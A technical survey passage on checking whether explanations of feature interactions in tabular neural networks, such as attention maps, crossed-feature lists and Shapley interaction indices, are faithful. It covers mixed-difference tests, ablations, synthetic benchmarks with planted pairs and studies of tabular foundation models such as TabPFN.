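DNN2LR takes crosses from a neural network, and a simple model with those crosses matches the network's accuracy. The crosses are therefore enough to predict the outcome about as well as the network does, but this doesn't show that the network uses them. Different functions can be equally accurate, as with the near-duplicate crosses Lyon × French and France × French.

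In the credit study, the simple regression's AUROC was 0.8 points higher than the network's. Two models that rank all the applicants in the same order have the same AUROC, so these two must rank some applicants differently. The higher AUROC is a reason to use the regression, which Liu and colleagues present as a model to deploy. But a bank that still uses the network can't rely on the regression to explain a particular rejection.

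A rebuild can succeed even with arbitrary pairs. On Criteo, the factorization machine was more accurate with randomly chosen pairs than with all pairs, so a random list would have passed the test. Rebuilding a deep model is even easier. AutoFIS used a factorization machine to select pairs, then gave them to IPNN, which feeds inner products into a deep network. The AUROC on Avazu was 0.7869 with the selected pairs and 0.7868 with all pairs. IPNN's deep network also receives the embeddings, so it could have reconstructed any pair missing from the list.

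An analyst can test whether a list of crosses describes the network by fitting the simple model to the network's log-odds instead of the true outcomes, so that it has to reproduce the network's mistakes too. The share of variance explained on new rows measures the agreement. Comparing this share with the shares for main effects alone and for several random lists of the same length shows how much the chosen pairs add. Even a high share shows agreement only on the combinations of feature values that occur in those rows, and swapping a cross for a near-duplicate would barely change it.

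A low share does not prove that the list is wrong, because the simple model may fit the crosses badly. In the credit study, GA²M, an additive model with pairwise terms, had an average AUROC of 74.4%, slightly below logistic regression without crosses. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting so many candidate pairs. Before rejecting a list, the analyst should check that the simple model can reproduce an artificial output built from the same crosses.

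## Testing an explanation by changing the inputs or the model

Two lists of crosses can reproduce a network's output equally well on every existing row and still give different predictions for new ones. An analyst can tell them apart by editing a row and running the network again, which usually takes a fraction of a second. Editing the network takes longer, and retraining it takes the longest. These slower tests do not replace editing a row, because analysts use them to answer different questions.

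### Four predictions for one pair

Suppose a film recommender's attention map shows a strong link between age and genre. To test the link on one row, a 20-year-old user and a thriller, the analyst needs the model's prediction for the original row, with the age changed to 50, with the genre changed to romance, and with both changed, keeping all other fields fixed. The outputs below are invented and are in log-odds.

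| | Thriller | Romance |
|---|---|---|
| Age 20 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Age 50 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A thriller raises the output by 0.9 at age 20 and by 0.4 at age 50, so the mixed difference is 0.5. If the two fields did not interact, the original row's output could be calculated from the other three as 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.7. The actual output is 0.5 higher, which multiplies the odds of a click by 1.65. Unlike an attention weight, the mixed difference has a sign and a unit, and it would be zero for an additive model.

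The measured interaction depends on the replacement values, or baseline. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) gives an example in which raising one feature adds 20 to the output at two values of a second feature and 60 at a third. The mixed difference is zero if the analyst compares the first two values, and 40 if the analyst compares either of them with the third.

One common baseline is each column's most frequent value. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the most frequent values among normal rows to compute mixed differences for all 91 pairs of columns in a bank's marketing data, with 20 random seeds. This baseline is easy to reproduce, but it compares each value with only one other value. Drawing baseline values from random rows covers more of the table, and the spread of results across draws shows how much the baseline matters. *Beyond Interaction Scores* instead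 sets the two features to chosen values in every row and averages the predictions, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

Pairs of fields share predictions, so testing every pair takes less computation than it would if each were tested separately. With one baseline, $n$ fields need $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ predictions per row, which is 29 for the seven fields of MovieLens-1M and 781 for Criteo's 39.

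### Comparing listed and unlisted pairs

The mean absolute mixed difference of a pair is almost never zero in a neural network, so a list of "strong" pairs needs a comparison group. Suppose 20 listed crosses average 0.12. If random unlisted crosses average 0.02, the listed interactions are strong by comparison, but if they average 0.11, the listed ones are barely stronger than a random selection. The unlisted crosses should occur about as often in the data as the listed ones, because a network may respond erratically to rare values it had little data to fit.

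A random sample shows what a typical unlisted pair looks like, but it often misses the few strong pairs that the list omits. If five of Criteo's 721 unlisted field pairs interact strongly, a sample of 100 includes at least one of them about half the time. The analyst can test all 741 field pairs instead. There may be billions of crosses of single values, so the analyst has to sample those, and the report should state how many were tested.

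For each baseline, the analyst can then rank the pairs by mixed difference and correlate that ranking with the explanation's. The analyst should also compare the baselines' rankings with each other, because if two of them correlate at only 0.6, a low correlation with attention may reflect the choice of baseline as much as a fault in the attention weights.

Agreement between two explanation methods is weaker evidence, because both can be wrong about the model. It also has to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. In *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*, Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023) divided columns into groups and compared the groups that attention, gradients and SHAP ranked highest. They counted two methods as matching if their top two groups had at least one in common, and their attention method matched the others in over 75%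 of cases on average. But two random choices would match 70% of the time with the five groups in their forest data, and 83% of the time with the four groups in their network intrusion data. Treviño Gavito and colleagues adopt a definition of explanation that requires plausibility but not faithfulness, so the comparison suits their purpose better than an auditor's.

### Combinations that never occur in the data

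Changing fields separately can produce a row unlike anything in the training data. If the analyst changes a user's city from Lyon to Osaka but leaves the country as France, the network still returns an output, but its training gives no reason to trust it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such outputs extrapolation. It also cites earlier work by Hooker and colleagues, who showed that an explanation can appear faithful only because the model behaves badly on unusual inputs.

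Sparse tables make this problem hard to avoid. Most possible crosses never occur in the data, so swapping users and films at random nearly always creates a new pair. Some new pairs still matter. Recommenders exist to score films that a user has not rated, so the model's response to Alice and Star Trek is relevant even if no row contains both. Other combinations are impossible, such as a user in Osaka, France, and a large mixed difference there has no practical consequence.

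The simplest remedy is to test only swaps for which each of the four combinations occurs in at least, say, 50 rows. This makes the results more trustworthy but restricts them to common values, so the analyst should report what share of the listed crosses met the threshold. The analyst can also change dependent fields together, such as city, country and language. This keeps the row realistic, but the mixed difference then applies to the whole group rather than to city alone.

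Another remedy is to train a generative model that fills in realistic values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this as the principled solution, though it requires training a second model and checking its validity. The generative model also brings back the problem with conditional functional ANOVA, in which even an additive network can appear to contain interactions.

A less demanding safeguard is to train a classifier to distinguish edited rows from real ones. The analyst then drops the edited rows that the classifier recognises most easily. If this changes the ranking of pairs, the ranking depended on extrapolation.

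### Detectors based on weights and derivatives

Several methods search for interactions without using attention weights or lasso coefficients, so they are useful as independent checks. Each has its own assumptions, and some of these fail on sparse tables.

Neural Interaction Detection needs no predictions at all. The survey by Tsang and colleagues describes how it traces strong weights from different features to hidden units that they share. For a pair of inputs, the score is

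$$\sum_u z_u \min\big(|W_{ui}|,\,|W_{uj}|\big),$$

where $W_{ui}$ is the weight from input $i$ to unit $u$ in the first layer, and $z_u$ measures the unit's influence on the output by multiplying the absolute weights of the later layers. The minimum ensures that a unit counts only if both inputs affect it.

The score treats inputs that share a unit as interacting there, but it ignores the unit's constant term, which can determine whether a ReLU unit crosses two binary features or only adds them. Because $z_u$ uses absolute values, two units whose effects cancel both add to the score. When the inputs are embeddings, the weights belong to embedding coordinates, and the analyst has to combine them into one score per pair of fields. The method is fast and can supply candidate interactions, as it does for GLIDER, but its scores do not measure effect sizes.

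Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee introduced in 2020, uses second derivatives instead. It averages the mixed derivative along a path from a baseline $x'$ to the row $x$:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

The terms for all pairs, including each feature with itself, add up to the difference between the two predictions. For $f = x_1x_2$ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the mixed difference is 1, but $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ are 0.25 each. The remaining 0.5 goes to the features' own terms, which a reader could easily mistake for main effects.

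Second derivatives miss the interactions in a ReLU network, so the analyst must replace ReLU with a smooth function and ends up explaining a slightly different model. One-hot data are also a problem, because the path from Lyon to Paris passes through embeddings that belong to no city. The result therefore depends on outputs that the network will never need to produce.

### Archipelago's two contexts

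Archipelago uses only a model's predictions, so it works with any model. For each pair of features, it computes the squared mixed difference in two contexts, the row's own values and the baseline, and averages the two results. It then merges overlapping pairs into larger sets.

Archipelago's pairwise test assumes that no interaction of more than three features requires some features at the row's values and others at the baseline. Suppose a model adds 1 to the output only when features A, B and C have the row's values and D has its baseline value. When Archipelago tests A and B, it sets C and D both to the row's values, which is wrong for D, and then both to the baseline, which is wrong for C. The score is therefore zero in both contexts. Archipelago detects A with D, B with D, and C with D, and merging these pairs recovers the full set of four features. But a ranked list of pairs would omit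 A with B, A with C, and B with C, which are half of the six pairs.

In their main experiment, Tsang and colleagues built four functions of 40 features. Every feature was 1 in the explained row and −1 in the baseline. The first function contained ordinary products. The others contained rules that return 1 only if every feature in a set has its required value, and most of these sets had 20 features. The table gives the AUROC for recovering interacting pairs, where 0.5 is chance.

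| Function | Archipelago | Two-way ANOVA | Neural Interaction Detection | Integrated Hessians | Shapley interaction index | Shapley Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two rules on the row's values | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.52 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One rule on baseline values, one on the row's | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.48 | – | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| One rule mixing both, one on the row's | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.56 | – | 0.51 | 0.51 |

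The last three functions strongly favour Archipelago. Their rules apply in exactly the contexts that Archipelago tests. A context drawn by coin flips would satisfy the other 18 conditions of a 20-feature rule only once in 262,144 draws on average. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the functions for these contexts and that the other detectors were not built for them. On ordinary products, four of the five other methods did as well as Archipelago. The experiment shows that detectors can miss an interaction that occurs only at one unusual combination of values, which may matter when explaining a single prediction, but it does not show that Archipelago is generally more accurate.

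They also applied Archipelago to an AutoInt model trained on the Avazu advertising data and found a positive interaction between device ID and banner position. They interpret this as the model using the device to decide where to place the banner. But AutoInt predicts clicks for a given banner position and doesn't choose the position. The true interactions in Avazu are also unknown, so the result can't be checked against them.

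### Shapley interactions and their approximation

Archipelago tests two contexts, whereas the Shapley interaction index averages over all of them. Let $T$ be the set of other features that take the row's values while the rest are masked or set to a baseline, and let $t$ be its size. With $n$ features, the index for a pair is

$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{T}\frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T),$$

where $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ is the mixed difference in that context. The weights give every size of $T$ the same total influence. The related Banzhaf index gives every set the same weight.

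Averaging signed differences can hide an interaction. For example, suppose the model is $x_1x_2 - 2x_1x_2x_3$, with all features at 1 in the row and 0 in the baseline. The mixed difference of the first two features is 1 when the third is 0 and −1 when the third is 1, so their Shapley interaction index is zero. Archipelago squares the differences before averaging them and gets 1. Both numbers are correct, but an analyst should expect the two methods to rank pairs like this one differently.

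The exact index requires a prediction for every subset of features, or about 550 billion predictions for Criteo's 39 fields. The computation is manageable for small tables. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports that a method for arbitrary models took 0.09 to 1.8 seconds per row to compute all pairs of eight features. For larger tables, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduced ProxySHAP in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. ProxySHAP runs the model on a sample of subsets and trains boosted trees to predict the output from which features are present. It can then compute the trees' interaction indices exactly and quickly. An optional final step uses the sampled subsets to estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and adds them to the result.

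The correction removes bias but adds noise, so it does not always help. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 features. For medium-sized tables, it improved the estimates only with more than 10,000 model runs. Without it, any two features that never appear on the same path through a tree get an index of exactly zero, so a zero may come from the trees rather than the model.

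Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the previous best methods, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models it explained were boosted trees, which could favour a proxy of the same kind, but it kept its advantage on TabPFN and other models without trees. These errors measure distance from the exact index, and even an accurate estimate can describe the model's responses to impossible rows, because the model has to make a prediction for every sampled subset, with the missing features filled in by whatever method the analyst chose.

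*SAILS* examines what form an interaction takes, which a single score does not show. It fits smooth curves to the model's local effects and classifies each pair's interaction as linear, a product of two single-feature functions, or neither. It works less well when features are strongly correlated or interact in larger groups.

### Changing or removing parts of the model

Input tests show what a network does, but not which part of it is responsible. To find out whether an attention layer or a particular cross produces an interaction, the analyst has to change that part and compare the outputs.

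| Change | A large effect shows | Little effect leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give all fields equal attention | The trained network depends on unequal weights in this layer | Other layers may do the same work |
| Give each field its average attention | Predictions depend on how the weights vary between rows | Interactions may come from the ReLU layers |
| Permute the weights within a row | The network depends on which field gets which weight | The value vectors may be nearly alike |
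| Remove a cross and keep the rest | The network uses the cross | The cross may be rare in the tested rows |
| Retrain without the cross | The other inputs cannot fully replace it | The original network may still use it |

Giving every field equal attention is an imprecise test of interactions because it also changes main effects. If genre normally receives a weight of 0.8 among seven fields, equal weights reduce it to 0.14, and accuracy may fall because genre now has too little influence. Replacing each weight with its average across examples avoids most of this problem. In the earlier example, where genre's weight was 0.8 for men and 0.4 for women, everyone would get 0.6. The mixed difference of gender and genre would fall from 0.8 to zero, because constant attention creates no interaction. In a real network, the mixed difference that remains comes from the ReLUs and the other layers.

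Removing a cross can reveal that the deep network also models the same interaction. In the earlier example, the cross has a coefficient of 2 and the deep network adds 1.5. Deleting the cross would leave a mixed difference of 1.5, which shows that the list of crosses described only part of the interaction.

Changes inside a network can also create unusual inputs, because later layers have never received the vectors that permuted weights produce. A large drop in accuracy may therefore reflect damage to those layers. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues met this problem in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), where they trained simple classifiers to predict the labels from TabPFN v2's internal vectors. Removing layer 9 cut the accuracy of an already trained classifier by 33 percentage points, but a classifier retrained on the altered vectors lost little accuracy, so the information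 was still there in a form that the old classifier could not use.

Retraining avoids such damage but lets the network compensate. If France × French is deleted, a retrained model can use Lyon × French instead and lose no accuracy, even though the original model depended on the deleted cross. Retraining therefore tests whether a cross is replaceable, not whether a particular network used it. Additive Groves, a 2008 method, trains tree models with and without each interaction, which makes it slow, according to the survey by Tsang and colleagues. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) reduces the computation by fitting the single-feature effects first, freezing them, and then training the pair terms. It ranks pairs by how much each pair's term alone lowers the error on new data. The top pairs matched those from another measure, but in a different order.

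Analysts can also add interactions to a model and retrain it. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, masked features in TabPFN to find sets of two or three that interact in individual rows. They then gave the most frequent sets to an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). On 35 small regression datasets, their method had an average rank of 3.5 among nine selection methods, compared with 4.6 for the EBM's usual search for pairs. The improvement shows that TabPFN can be used to find useful interactions in data with fewer than ten features, but the test doesn't measure how much TabPFN's own predictions depend on them.

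### The dispute over attention in language models

The tests of equal and permuted attention come from a dispute about language models that began in 2019. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, permuted the attention weights of trained text classifiers and found that the predictions often changed little. They also constructed very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They argued that if many sets of weights give the same output, the set the model used cannot explain it.

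Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative weights separately for each text, while a real network must produce the weights for all texts from one set of parameters. They also found that networks with equal attention weights performed about as well on some of the tasks. Those tasks did not need attention, so permuting the weights in them reveals little about attention in tasks that do. They concluded that attention can be an explanation, depending on what one requires of an explanation.

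Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether the input with the most attention supports the model's prediction. They removed that word or image region and checked whether the model became less confident, averaging over three ways of removing it to reduce the influence of unusual inputs. The model became more confident in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images, so in those cases the input had reduced the model's confidence. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which supplies a sign, lowered these rates to between 2% and 6%.

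Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defended attention against the argument from alternative weights. That argument relies on the fact that different weights can give the same weighted sum. If three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give 1. The weights are not unique if the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value vectors by more than one. Naim and Asher removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the sum, which turns both sets in the example into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). They found that the alternative weights from the earlier dispute mostly reduced to nearly the same values as the originals.

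They also claim that the reduced weights are always non-negative and so remain a probability distribution, but this is false. For the same three values, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). The reduced weights are still unique, but readers can't always interpret them as shares of attention.

### What carries over to tables

The problem with signs also applies to tabular models, because their softmax weights are positive too. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about tasks that do not need attention applies as well, so before interpreting an attention map, an analyst should check that using equal attention weights reduces the model's accuracy.

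Uniqueness is easier to check on a table than on text, because a model for a given table has the same number of tokens in every row, while texts vary in length. With value vectors of 16 numbers, the attention weights can be unique for MovieLens-1M's seven fields but not for Criteo's 39. TabPFN-2.5 has value vectors of 64 numbers and puts several columns into each token, so by Naim and Asher's condition its attention between features stops being unique at about 100 columns.

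Weights are unique if someone could recover them from the layer's output. Unique weights can still be constant, in which case they create no interaction.

For tables, replacing each attention weight with its field's average across rows is also better than using equal or permuted weights. The average is a natural reference point because the seventh field, for example, is the same field in every row, whereas the seventh word differs from text to text, so its average weight means little.

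### Interventions in tabular foundation models

In 2026, several teams applied such tests to pretrained tabular models. Biloš and colleagues studied TabPFN v2, which alternates between attention among the columns of a row and attention among the rows of a column. At layer 9, the row attention is sharply concentrated, with the largest weight averaging 0.925. When they used these weights to take a vote among the labels of the training rows, the result correlated with the model's predicted probabilities at 0.89 on average over 49 datasets. Making the weights equal cut the model's accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, the same as always guessing the most common class.

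This is strong evidence that TabPFN v2 needs unequal row attention at this layer. Biloš and colleagues note that it shows only that this attention is necessary, since later layers may also contribute when there are many classes. The weights connect rows, so we can use them to identify the training examples that influenced a prediction but not the pairs of features that interact. For example, a weight of 0.9 on another customer's row does not show whether the two customers matched on age, income or a combination of both.

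The same test gave a different result for TabICLv2, a model of similar accuracy. Removing any one of its 12 main blocks lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points, but making attention equal in all 12 lowered it by 29 points. An analyst who tested one block at a time would have wrongly concluded that the model hardly uses attention.

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave TabPFN-2.5 data in which the outcome was $ab + c$, so that only $a$ and $b$ interact. In the first layer, two of the three heads for attention between features had equally concentrated weights. Removing one of them changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of either other head in any layer, while removing the other had almost no effect. Concentrated attention is therefore not enough to show that a head matters. But Gupta and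 colleagues measured changes in the prediction, not in the mixed difference of $a$ and $b$, so the important head may process the product, the additive term or both.

The clearest evidence about individual features comes from *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a study of why some models ignore useless columns better than others. Adding seven useless columns for every real one in 42 datasets lowered the median share of variance explained by 0.071 for TabDPT, which represents each row by a single vector, but by only 0.001 for TabPFN v2, which keeps features separate. Because the two models also differ in their training data, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks of both designs on identical linear tasks. Keeping features separate brought predictions much closer to the optimum when few features mattered, but made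 almost no difference when all of them did.

Zhao and colleagues then reduced the messages from one feature by 10% in a chosen layer. A message is the value vector multiplied by its attention weight, and the weights themselves stayed the same. They measured the effect on the model's linear coefficient for every feature, using tasks in which only one of ten features affected the outcome. In TabPFN v2, which groups features in twos, reducing the messages from the group with the relevant feature mainly changed that group's coefficients. In the last layer, the effect on rows awaiting a prediction, relative to each feature's association with the outcome, was 2.3 times as strong for this group as for groups without the relevant feature. The path through feature attention therefore depends on the task. They caution that this doesn't show where the model computes which features are relevant.

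These tasks were linear, so they contained no interactions. Feature attention can be necessary even for an additive prediction, because the model still has to weight each feature. Even when a layer is necessary for predictions that involve interactions, its individual weights are not interaction scores. A layer with seven fields has 49 weights per head, and equalising them all at once gives only one number for the whole layer.

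A test of whether attention helps to produce the interaction between two fields has to measure that interaction. For age and genre, an analyst could reduce the messages from age to genre by 10% and recompute the pair's mixed difference, then repeat the test by reducing the messages between age and several other fields instead. If the mixed difference falls only when the messages between age and genre are reduced, that part of the attention layer helps to produce the interaction. If reducing those messages leaves it unchanged, the interaction arises elsewhere, even if the attention weight between the two fields is large.

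## Checking an explanation against known answers and repeated fits

Mixed differences test an explanation of one trained network. To judge whether an explanation method is reliable on other tables, an analyst can run it on synthetic data with known interactions. On real data, where the true pairs are unknown, the analyst can at least refit the model and check whether the method finds the same pairs.

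### Planting pairs in a synthetic table

An analyst who writes the formula for the outcome knows every mixed difference in it. A useful test dataset contains interacting pairs that are hard to find and features that resemble members of a pair but are not. This design for a click model has 12 fields and 100,000 rows. The log-odds of a click are a constant plus the terms in the middle column.

| Planted item | Term in the log-odds | Failure it exposes |
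|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair: phone and evening | 0.5 phone + 0.5 evening + phone × evening | Missing an easy interaction |
| Pair without main effects: $s$ and $t$, each −1 or 1 with equal probability | $0.7\,st$ | Screening on single features |
| Rare pair: one city and one app, together in 50 rows | 2 city × app | Dropping or inflating rare crosses |
| Correlated decoy: a copy of phone that is right in 95% of rows | None | Naming the copy instead of phone |
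| Additive decoys: age and price | 1.5 age + 1.5 price | Mistaking importance for interaction |
| Three noise fields | None | Reporting chance patterns |

The features $s$ and $t$ have no average effect alone, like the coin flips in an exclusive-or. A method that first screens single features will therefore discard both, even though their mixed difference of 2.8 is the largest in the table.

The additive decoys matter most for attention maps. Age and price should receive a lot of attention because they strongly affect clicks, and a reader who treats their two bright columns as a pair will report an interaction that does not exist. Varying the number of rows that contain the rare pair, say from 5 to 500, shows how much data a method needs to find it.

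Invented columns are tidier than real ones, so the analyst can instead keep the columns of a real click table and invent only the outcome, which preserves the real sparsity and correlations. Schiekiera and colleagues built their comparison of lasso methods this way. The analyst should also generate a second outcome with all the crosses removed, to see how many pairs a method reports when there are no real interactions to find.

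The 12 fields form 66 pairs, three of which are planted. A method that ranks two of the planted pairs at the top and the third, which has no main effects, last still has a recovery AUROC of 0.67. The analyst should therefore also report the rank of each planted pair and repeat the test on several random tables.

### Planted, learned and reported

The network may not have learned a pair that was planted in the data. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that faithfulness tests should not rely on the correct answers applies here too. The analyst needs to compute the pair's mixed difference in the trained network before judging the explanation.

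| Planted | Mixed difference in the network | On the list | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Large | No | The explanation missed an interaction |
| Yes | Near zero | No | The network did not learn the pair, and the explanation is right |
| Yes | Near zero | Yes | The explanation is right about the data and wrong about the network |
| No | Large | Yes | The network learned a decoy, and the explanation is right |

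A score that compares the list only with the planted pairs would get the last three rows wrong. If a method needs only predictions, as Archipelago does, the analyst can skip training and apply the method directly to the formula. Attention weights exist only inside a network, so an analyst checking them cannot skip the middle column.

### Attention maps scored against a known graph

Dubbeldam and colleagues ran the most direct test of attention maps on data with a known structure. They examined FT-Transformer and three other networks, FiGNN, T2G-Former and INCE, which treat columns as nodes of a graph and pass messages between them. Each synthetic table had ten variables, and they picked one at random as the target. In the true graph, an edge joins two variables that remain dependent when all the others are known.

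They made three tables with each of two generators. The first draws a random graph, in which each possible edge has a probability of 0.267, and then a multivariate normal distribution with exactly those dependences. The second is a causal model in which three hidden random inputs feed ten variables arranged in layers. Each variable is a non-linear function of its parents, such as $(x_1x_2+x_3^2)/3$, plus noise. To turn the causal model into an undirected graph, they dropped the arrows and joined any two variables that share a child or a hidden parent.

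They trained the networks only to predict the target, on 1,000 to 4,000 rows, and tuned each one over 50 trials. For the attention-based models, they averaged the weights over test rows, layers and heads, using the rescaling described earlier. For comparison, they ran BDgraph, a Bayesian method that estimates the graph directly. The table gives the AUROC for recovering edges from 4,000 training rows.

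| Table | FT-Transformer | FiGNN | INCE | T2G-Former | BDgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Normal 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Normal 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Causal 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Causal 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Causal 3 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The four networks average about 0.5, and BDgraph does far better on five of the six tables. Recovery was about as poor in a further run on two of the tables, which used more data (up to 100,000 rows) and untuned networks.

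Individual results varied around the average. On the first causal table, FT-Transformer recovered more of the graph than BDgraph. On the second, it ranked missing edges above true ones at every sample size. FiGNN's scores are partly an artefact, because it has no node for the target and Dubbeldam and colleagues filled in zeros for the target's edges. With those zeros, random scores for all other pairs of nodes would give an AUROC of 0.35 in a graph with 12 edges, five of them at the target.

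Retraining the networks with messages allowed only along the true edges usually improved predictions, especially with little data. On the first causal table with 1,000 rows, the share of variance explained rose from 0.62 to 0.69 for INCE and from 0.61 to 0.70 for T2G-Former, but only from 0.69 to 0.70 for FT-Transformer. With 4,000 rows the gains were smaller. TabPFN, which received no graph, reached 0.72 on the same 1,000 rows.

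Dubbeldam and colleagues argue from the gains that models should capture interactions accurately. A simpler explanation is that the true graph restricts the network to the useful columns, since the target's node can receive messages only from its true neighbours. FiGNN, which pools all the nodes before predicting, gained little or nothing from the true graph. T2G-Former also gained less when the team changed it to pool its nodes in the same way.

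### What the failed graphs rule out

These results are strong evidence against reading an averaged attention map as a graph of which columns depend on each other. Dubbeldam and colleagues conclude that the learned interactions should not be used for interpretation at all. That does not follow for interactions in the sense of non-additivity, because the study's ground truth is dependence between columns, which is a different quantity.

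The graph can join two inputs that don't interact. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and the target is $x_1+x_2$ plus a little noise. The target and $x_1$ together determine $x_2$ almost exactly, so the graph joins the two inputs, although their mixed difference is zero. In the normal tables, the best prediction of one variable from the others is a weighted sum, so a faithful list of non-additive pairs would be empty. In the causal formula $(x_1x_2+x_3^2)/3$, only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, but the graph joins all three parents.

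If the target is binary, every combination of values can occur, and the graph has no edge between $x_1$ and $x_2$, then the joint probability is a product of one factor without $x_2$ and another without $x_1$. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, so the true log-odds are additive in the two inputs. A correct dependence graph can therefore rule out an interaction between two inputs, but it can't establish that a joined pair interacts. Dubbeldam and colleagues set aside the crosses used in click models as a different notion of interaction.

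Training also does little to make the networks learn most of the graph. Of the 45 pairs of variables, 36 are pairs of inputs, and in the normal tables the edges between inputs don't affect the best prediction of the target.

Learning which inputs are the target's neighbours could still help the networks predict the target. On a typical graph of this kind, a map would score about 0.60 if its row for the target ranked the true neighbours above all other entries in the map and the non-neighbours below them, with everything else random. FT-Transformer scored between 0.45 and 0.52 on the normal tables, so its averaged map did not clearly identify even the target's neighbours. The information may be missing from the attention weights, or averaging over layers and heads may have destroyed it. Dubbeldam and colleagues report no strong evidence that another way of aggregating would help.

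Another read-out from the same networks might recover non-additive pairs, but this remains open. A fair test would train the networks on a table with planted interactions and compare how well four read-outs recover them: the averaged attention map, the first-layer weights, the variation of those weights between rows, and mixed differences. If only the mixed differences recovered the planted pairs, the networks would have learned the interactions, but the attention maps would not show them.

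### Recovering features that matter only together

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether six models can identify the features behind an outcome, including features that matter only jointly. Their tables contain signals that enter the formula, redundant columns that enter it as an average with a signal, proxies that are correlated with a signal but do not enter it, and unrelated null columns. With ten features, the interaction-only formula is a single product:

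$$y=\frac{X_1+X_1'}{2}\,X_2+\text{noise}.$$

$X_1'$ is the redundant column, $X_2$ has a proxy, and the other six columns are null. No column has any predictive value alone.

Which columns count as important depends on how importance is defined. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen illustrate this with $y=ZW+\text{noise}$ and a column $Q$ that is a proxy for $Z$. The table gives results for their example when $Q$ and $Z$ have a correlation of 0.9, $Z$ and $W$ are independent, and importance is measured as a share of the variance of $ZW$.

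| Definition of importance | $Z$ | $W$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra value once the other two are known | 0.190 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley: extra value averaged over all orders | 0.230 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

The proxy $Q$ receives Shapley credit because it can stand in for $Z$ when $Z$ is missing. That credit correctly reflects the information in the columns, but it would be wrong as an explanation of a network that ignores $Q$.

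For the main test on interactions, they used SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to reductions in prediction error. They told it how many columns had positive Shapley importance and checked whether it chose the right ones, so $F_1$ is the share of chosen columns that are correct. On the interaction-only task with ten features, $F_1$ was 0.96 for TabPFN-3, 0.95 for TabICLv2 and CatBoost, 0.92 for LightGBM and 0.89 for XGBoost. The elastic net, a linear regression with both a lasso penalty and a penalty on squared coefficients, scored 0.36. Choosing columns at random would give about 0.37, so the elastic net did no better than chance, because it cannot represent a product without crosses among its inputs.

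The high scores show that these models use features that cannot be detected one at a time, which many screening methods would have discarded. They do not show that SAGE found the interacting pairs, because SAGE gives each column a single number and does not identify which columns are multiplied together. The three columns in the formula form three pairs, but only two interact, since $X_1$ and $X_1'$ are added together. When the proxy also counts as important, there are six pairs, and still only two interact.

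The setting was also favourable because SAGE filled in missing features from their true distribution, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate. SAGE was too slow to run on 50 features, so Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used faster methods, one of which retrains the model without each column in turn. With this method, the foundation models usually picked the right columns about as often as the boosted trees. One exception was the interaction-only task with 50 features, 1,000 rows and a correlation of 0.9 within the related pairs of columns, where $F_1$ was 0.67 for TabPFN-3, 0.57 for TabICLv2 and 0.75 on average for the boosted trees.

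### Other tests of attention on known features

Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024), in *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, report better results for attention. Their sTabNet, a sparse network designed mainly for biological data, has an attention layer that gives each input feature a weight. They generated tables with 1,000 rows, six classes, ten informative features and 90 noise features, and varied how hard the classes were to separate. Attention distinguished informative features from noise more clearly than XGBoost's importance scores or its SHAP values. When they added more noise features, XGBoost's importance scores for the informative features fell, while sTabNet's attention weights for them held steady.

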